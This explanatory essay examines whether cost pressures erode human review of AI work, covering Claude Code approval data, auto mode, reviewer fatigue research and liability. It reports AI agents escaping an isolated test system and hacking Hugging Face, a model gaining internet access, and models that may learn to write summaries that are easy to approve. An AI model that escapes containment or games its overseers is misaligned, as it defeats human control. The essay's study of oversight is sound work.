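Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task and adds little, and augmentation, where the user and the AI work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use of Claude within companies' own software as automation, compared with about half of use on its website, Claude.ai.

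Later reports show no clear move towards automation. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which used one week of data, found a slight rise in business use as well.

However, people have moved to products that encourage them to delegate. Anthropic's latest report, *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. For example, producing a blog post typically involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single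 instruction in Claude Code.

In the June report, the kinds of output that people delegated most also used the most computing, so a seller that charges for computing earns more from them. But users took a more active part in conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations. These conversations had 1.5 times as many turns as those about the tasks of the worst-paid third and used about twice as much text.

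None of these figures measures the number of reviewers. A request to translate a document counts as automation and a long conversation counts as augmentation, whether or not the user checks the output.

### Letting a coding agent act without approval

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user switched these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.)

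Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is reasonable, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. An interruption shows that somebody was watching that turn, but there is no way to tell how many people were watching the other 91%.

The study also examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest tasks but 67% of the most complex. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic could not see what customers' staff did with the results. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the study is a poor guide to insurance or medicine.

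In March 2026 Anthropic began testing auto mode, which replaces most user approvals in Claude Code with a second AI system that reads each command and blocks those that look dangerous. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent requests for approval had kept users from starting a large task and walking away. On August 14 auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, though users can change it.

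By then many people had stopped reading Claude Code's requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of sessions began with the checks switched off. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

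Only six of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode, so a person checking alongside it would have cut the number of commands that got through from 116 to 110. Under the review rule, a reviewer who adds so little is rarely worth paying for.

The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a person guarding a company's live database would. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

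People review more carefully when the question is worth their time. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. At Adobe, which uses auto mode, engineers review the finished changes to web pages instead of each step.

Customers who dropped manual approval mostly wanted to save time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the manager in charge at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands. Anthropic's own reasons were safety, convenience and output, and it did not mention the cost of computing. Agents that run for hours use more chips, but subscribers mostly pay a fixed monthly price, so the extra use costs Anthropic money. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also admits in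 its prospectus to underestimating how much computing it would need. Pressure from capital costs is therefore possible here but unlikely.

### Reviewers who were never hired

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 of the company's American business customers, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make the sample representative (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position (Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, 2026). Ten companies had hired more people, mainly to introduce the AI.

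One company had planned to hire reviewers to check documents against its approval rules. It gave the checking to an AI agent and cut the planned hiring by more than 90%. Nobody lost a job, so layoff counts would not include this case, although it removed people from a checking role more directly than most layoffs do. Another company decided it did not need junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

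Neely's account does not connect either decision to the cost of hardware. Both companies had an ordinary reason to save on wages.

Anthropic is a more interesting case because it uses AI heavily and has large hardware bills. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. Even if they spent all of that time reading, they would get through less than half of the output.

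*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occurred because an agent needed human input. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they now read more summaries and less of the work itself. The same shortage of attention would arise at any company whose agents produced this much, whether or not it had chips to pay for. Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report shortly before it sold shares, since the findings make its product look powerful.

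Other companies have kept their reviewers or added some. Ynetnews' *The revolution that got expensive* describes firms that bought AI to save on staff and then had to employ skilled people to check its output for factual errors. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One, at a global software company, compared AI to "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant checking. At a government ministry, by contrast, 94% of staff used AI every day while officials were still writing the rules for it.

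### Payroll and computing budgets

A company that needs cash for data centres can get some of it by cutting its payroll, even if AI does none of the work of the employees it lays off. OODA Loop's *AI isn’t replacing jobs. AI spending is* summarises an argument that the financial stress of this spending, together with earlier overhiring and fear of recession, explains recent layoffs better than AI adoption does.

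In April 2026, Meta told staff that it would dismiss about a tenth of them, roughly 8,000 people, partly to offset its other investments. It thus came close to naming capital spending as a reason for the layoffs. But if each employee cost the company $400,000 a year, the cut would save $3.2 billion a year, only about 2% of its planned capex for 2026.

The connection is plausible at Oracle, which has much more debt for its size. In January 2026, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the company could free up $8–10 billion by cutting 20,000–30,000 jobs, though Oracle did not give this as its explanation.

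Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about money and "not even really AI-driven, not right now". He said the company had built up too many layers of management. Ynetnews reports that Uber used up its yearly budget for AI coding tools early, but that its technology chief said the company was not considering slower hiring of engineers "at this stage".

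Some companies say that AI has taken over the work. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so it had a commercial interest in saying this. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all of these layoffs were in the United States, they would be about 0.3% of the total.

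The count depends on what companies choose to say. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for layoffs, because investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff. The count also leaves out decisions not to hire, which were the more common effect among Anthropic's customers.

Even an accurate count would tell us little about oversight, because it would not separate reviewers from other employees.

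### Meta's risk reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, employees had checked before release whether changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Under the new system, the team that made a change would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI, with a list of risks and conditions. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the conditions.

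Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. Documents NPR obtained showed it was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that faster releases with less scrutiny would raise the risks. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual ones.

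Meta is the clearest case of a large AI company removing reviewers. The reviewers checked other employees' products, and AI took over the checking rather than the work being checked. That can still weaken the oversight of AI, because many of the products Meta releases now contain AI.

Meta said the change would speed up decisions. Nobody has published evidence that Meta needed the reviewers' wages to pay for data centres, and the timing makes that unlikely, because NPR's report came more than a year before the quarter of 2026 in which Meta's capex exceeded the cash its business generated. Pressure to release products quickly is a more plausible cause. Spending on hardware may have added to that pressure, but so would competition with other social networks.

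### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the AI assistant and did not restore all of the jobs.

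In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the employees stay.

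Both companies wanted to spend less on wages, and neither owned the data centres behind its AI. Neither cited capital costs when explaining its decisions. The two cases support the simpler account, in which a company buying AI cuts people to save money and brings them back when errors cost more than it expected.

Amazon builds AI and data centres and uses AI in its own work. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, some of them linked to AI-assisted changes. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Some engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle, but Amazon denied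 that the cuts had caused the outages.

If those engineers were right, Amazon would be an example of the whole chain, from hardware spending to job cuts to weaker oversight. A connection between capital spending and the outages is plausible but unproven. Jassy had denied that money was behind the 2025 cuts, and no published document makes the connection.

All three companies acted after somebody noticed a problem. Klarna's customers could tell when the service was poor, the bank's employees could count the calls, and an outage at Amazon stops people from shopping. But an insurer may wrongly refuse a claim without anyone ever noticing. Reversals will therefore be most common where errors are easy to see, so the number of reversals is a poor measure of how often companies removed reviewers who were still needed.

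### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Developers also decide how much human checking a model receives before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The newspaper's sources said the company wanted to release models quickly to stay ahead of its rivals.

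Anthropic made a more formal change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from its policy. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

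Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave hardware costs as a reason for these changes. But competition and capital costs are hard to separate, because a developer that falls behind loses customers whose payments it needs to meet its contracts. A developer without hardware bills would still want to keep up with its rivals, but it could survive longer if it fell behind.

Anthropic has also turned down business that would have reduced human control. It refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, the same month Anthropic weakened its own policy on pauses, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute was still in the courts in October.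 Anthropic already had large computing bills when it refused, so the need for revenue did not decide the matter.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic commits to developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity and tells investors that its trust is independent enough to ensure that it is "striking this balance appropriately". Public benefit status lets directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in a particular decision, but does not oblige them to do so whenever the two conflict.

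The trust also has less control than its power to elect most of the board suggests. It alone chooses three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must approve the appointment. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine the company's everyday decisions, which would include how many people check an AI agent's work.

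The company warns in its prospectus that its agents may work faster than human reviewers can monitor them, and that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, Mills reports. It also warns that Claude writes a growing share of its code and carries out some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment. It adds that failing to meet some of its obligations could set off defaults on others and force it to repay debts early.

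Anthropic's prospectus covers both the hardware bills and the shortage of human attention, but the company does not say that the first causes the second. It says reviewers fall behind because the agents are fast and numerous. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also inferred that Anthropic would not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry did the same.

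Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion and trading began on November 19, 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares ended the first day 17% above the offer price. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, had told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

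### Pauses in training

Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

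The delay is evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction, though it is short and does not affect smaller experiments. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

OpenAI paused some of its model development twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), where it also announced that every model must now pass one review before staff can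 use it and another before release. OpenAI expects to spend far more than it earns for years, so its pauses show that even a developer with a great need for revenue will sometimes stop work it considers unsafe.

The cost of a pause depends on what else the developer can use its chips for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on computing for research and future models. If all that computing had stood idle for six weeks, the company would have wasted about $2.3 billion. The real cost was probably much lower, because the smaller experiments continued and Anthropic could use some of the chips to serve customers. A developer with few customers would have to pay for idle chips while its rivals kept training.

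## How well people oversee AI when there are fewer of them

Anthropic still employs people to review its agents' work, but the agents produce so much that reviewers don't have time to read most of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". Scrutiny can decline long before anything visibly goes wrong.

A company that gives each reviewer twice as many cases halves the cost of reviewing a case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the detection rate falls. Psychologists have studied similar questions since the 1940s, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to test people who oversee AI agents.

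### Less time for each case

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people catch when they write code with an AI agent. In the experiment, 36 people who knew Python each used an agent to write six short pieces of code. Two of the six contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work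 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so this doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

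A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

### Approval in 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. If they did not match, a company doctor signed a refusal. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

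Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and sped up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said nobody had gone without care, because the review took place after treatment.

The reply addresses the harm to patients more than the quality of the review. A patient whose claim Cigna refused could still face a bill, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. The doctors were still in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition, because they signed every refusal. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

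### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators missed German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated their job in a laboratory, where people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

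Mackworth found that taking a break, getting a telephone call or being told how well they were doing could restore people's performance. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) explains that psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tired observers may get worse at recognising the signal, become more reluctant to report it, or stop looking. These experiments are most relevant to a human on the loop, such as the operator in the Tempe crash, who had little to do for long periods.

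When errors are rare, people who decide on one case after another miss a larger share of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same tendency.

Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more.

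The arithmetic is easier to follow with three reviewers. If each independently catches a share *d* of the errors, a majority vote catches

*d*³ + 3*d*²(1 − *d*)

Three reviewers who each catch 80% of the errors catch 90% by majority vote, but three who each catch 40% catch only 35%. If the company instead acted whenever any one reviewer raised an alarm, the second group would catch 78% but raise more false alarms.

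Better AI makes fewer errors, which may lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of them, but fewer errors may still get through overall. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%. In 1,000 cases, 6 errors get through instead of 20.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias can lower the detection rate even when a reviewer has enough time. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI showed which parts of the image it had relied on.

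Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the American military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public.

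Repeated requests for approval can wear down experts as well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a central weakness of checking each action. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

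### Skills lost through disuse

Reviewers who no longer do the work themselves may forget how to judge it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this kind of skill loss at four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures but only 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a relative fall of about 21%.

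*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. If a claims reviewer's detection rate of 80% fell in the same proportion, it would become 63%.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these effects reinforce one another when people oversee AI agents. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

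According to the paper, agents make this worse because the user has to follow a long stream of plans and actions, foresee what might go wrong and approve requests, all while trying to finish the task. Many people cope by approving faster. If a developer then uses those approvals to train its next model, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on existing evidence rather than a new experiment: earlier research on automation, the Polish study, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise agents. They also cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for which Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests.

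This evidence shows that people take shortcuts and that practice matters. Little of it tests the central claim that the same people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of overseeing it. The effect on training is a prediction. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against a rapid loss of skill, because people who often gave agents long tasks caught about as many defects as people who seldom did.

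Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that agents act rather than just offering pages to read, and are improving too fast for people to catch up. These differences may make it hard to adapt, but only longer studies can show whether people manage it.

### How overload makes review easier to cut

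Under the review rule, a deployer that bears all the damage gains from review if *R* < *dpL*. The damage per error therefore has to be more than *R* / (*dp*). If a review costs $15 and the AI makes an error in 10% of cases, the result depends on the detection rate:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review pays if an error does more damage than |
|---|---|
| 80% | $187.50 |
| 60% | $250 |
| 40% | $375 |
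| 20% | $750 |

Suppose each error does $300 of damage. An alert reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth paying for, but a tired one who catches 40% is not. A company that has worn out its reviewers can therefore correctly calculate that dismissing them would save money, though it might reach the opposite conclusion if it first improved their working conditions.

But doubling a reviewer's caseload also halves the cost of each review, from $15 to $7.50. If the detection rate halves too, from 80% to 40%, review still pays for itself when the average error costs more than $187.50. The company has no new reason to dismiss the reviewer, although 60 errors in every 1,000 cases now get through instead of 20.

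Overloading reviewers makes review easier to cut only if the share of errors they catch falls faster than the cost of review. Fatigue, lost skills and the rarity of errors can cause this, because reviewers then catch a smaller share of errors for the same pay.

Capital costs could start this process indirectly if a seller with idle chips encourages its customers to run more agents per reviewer. Once those reviewers are overloaded, a customer may dismiss them for its own reasons.

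### When a reviewer adds little

Human review can also make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks. When the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person tended to lower accuracy.

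Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case is probably more common. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors who used AI made better diagnoses than doctors with ordinary resources, but not clearly better than the AI's alone.

When an AI makes few errors, a reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. If an AI gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 4. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct answers, they introduce about 10 new errors.

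Software can sometimes do the checking instead of people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could take a person a long time to sort out.

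A person who catches only a small share of errors can still be valuable if software misses those errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. But agents often found problems by reading code and records, while the scientist often noticed that a result made no scientific sense. A company that looks only at the overall detection rate could dismiss the one reviewer who catches scientifically implausible results.

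### Reviewing fewer cases more carefully

A company can sometimes catch more errors by asking people to review fewer of an AI's actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that when reviewers get tired, sending them every action can be less safe than sending them only some.

Suppose an AI handles 400 cases a day and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer who hurries through all 400 catches 30% of the errors, or 12. The same reviewer could instead check 100 cases carefully and catch 80% of the errors in them. If software flags the riskiest 80 cases and these contain 24 of the errors, the reviewer catches about 19. Checking 20 of the other cases at random in the remaining time finds about one more, for a total of about 20 errors instead of 12 at the same wage.

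The random checks matter because the software will overlook some kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases brought errors down to the target in 17 jurisdictions, while combining this with ordinary review did so in 25.

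A company can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers are doing. Many airports insert fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed one. If a company planted 50 errors in an AI's work and the reviewer caught 30, it would estimate that the reviewer catches 60% of such errors, give or take about 14 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or more training.

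Results for planted targets are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only adding short periods with many targets and feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms. Epping and colleagues had more success on a website where people label medical images. When they raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the images that came with feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection more than having a second person read each scan.

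Better displays do not always help either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, added a checklist and links to the evidence to an agent's record of its work. Twelve employees of a technology company then judged whether the agent's answers were right. Their accuracy rose only from 73% with the original display to 77% with the new one, and the results imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original.

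Involving people before the agent acts may be more useful. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 people. Agents took fewer harmful or mistaken actions when oversight centred on a plan. But once such an action was under way, people with a plan were not much better at correcting it.

Developers can also reduce the need for review by making it clearer which answers to doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of the results reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

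### Work that still needs checking

AI still makes many mistakes in long and open-ended work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at that time did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, which means it still fell short on nearly three in five projects.

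The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Errors in such work are common, so a reviewer is likely to find some. The review rule therefore favours paying for a reviewer even if the detection rate is modest. Having a model check its own work may be a poor substitute, because Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

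## What makes companies keep human oversight

Even where AI makes many mistakes, a deployer gains from a reviewer only if the review costs less than it saves the deployer (*R* < *bdpL*). In the earlier example, a reviewer who costs $15 a case prevents $24 of damage. An insurer that bears half the damage saves only $12, so it drops the review. Courts, insurers, customers and better software can each change a term in this rule, and lawmakers can require a reviewer even when the deployer would lose money on one.

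### Paying for mistakes

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, raises *b*, the share of the damage that the deployer bears. If courts made the insurer pay for 70% of the damage instead of 50%, the reviewer would save it $16.80 a case, more than the $15 the reviewer costs. Keeping the reviewer would save the insurer money at any share above 62.5%.

Even a law that makes the insurer liable for all the damage may not raise *b* that far, because customers have to notice the mistake, complain and win. If customers overall recover half of what they lose, the insurer bears only half the damage. Courts could raise the insurer's share to 70% by awarding customers who win 1.4 times their loss, but they usually reserve extra damages for serious misconduct.

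The type of liability also affects whether companies keep reviewers. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the insurer bears all the damage, it gains from having a reviewer who catches more than half of the errors. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court accepts that having a reviewer counts as reasonable care, the insurer pays nothing for errors with a reviewer and $30 a case without one, so it gains even from a reviewer who catches nothing. Negligence law can therefore do more to keep reviewers employed, but it makes them effective only if courts examine how they work.

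### The law in late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

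California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). That is an allegation, and a company can want growth for reasons other than its hardware bills.

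The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. An order to hand over profits or change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. But the case concerns a developer's own tests, so even a complete win for California would do little to change how an insurer checks claims.

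Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

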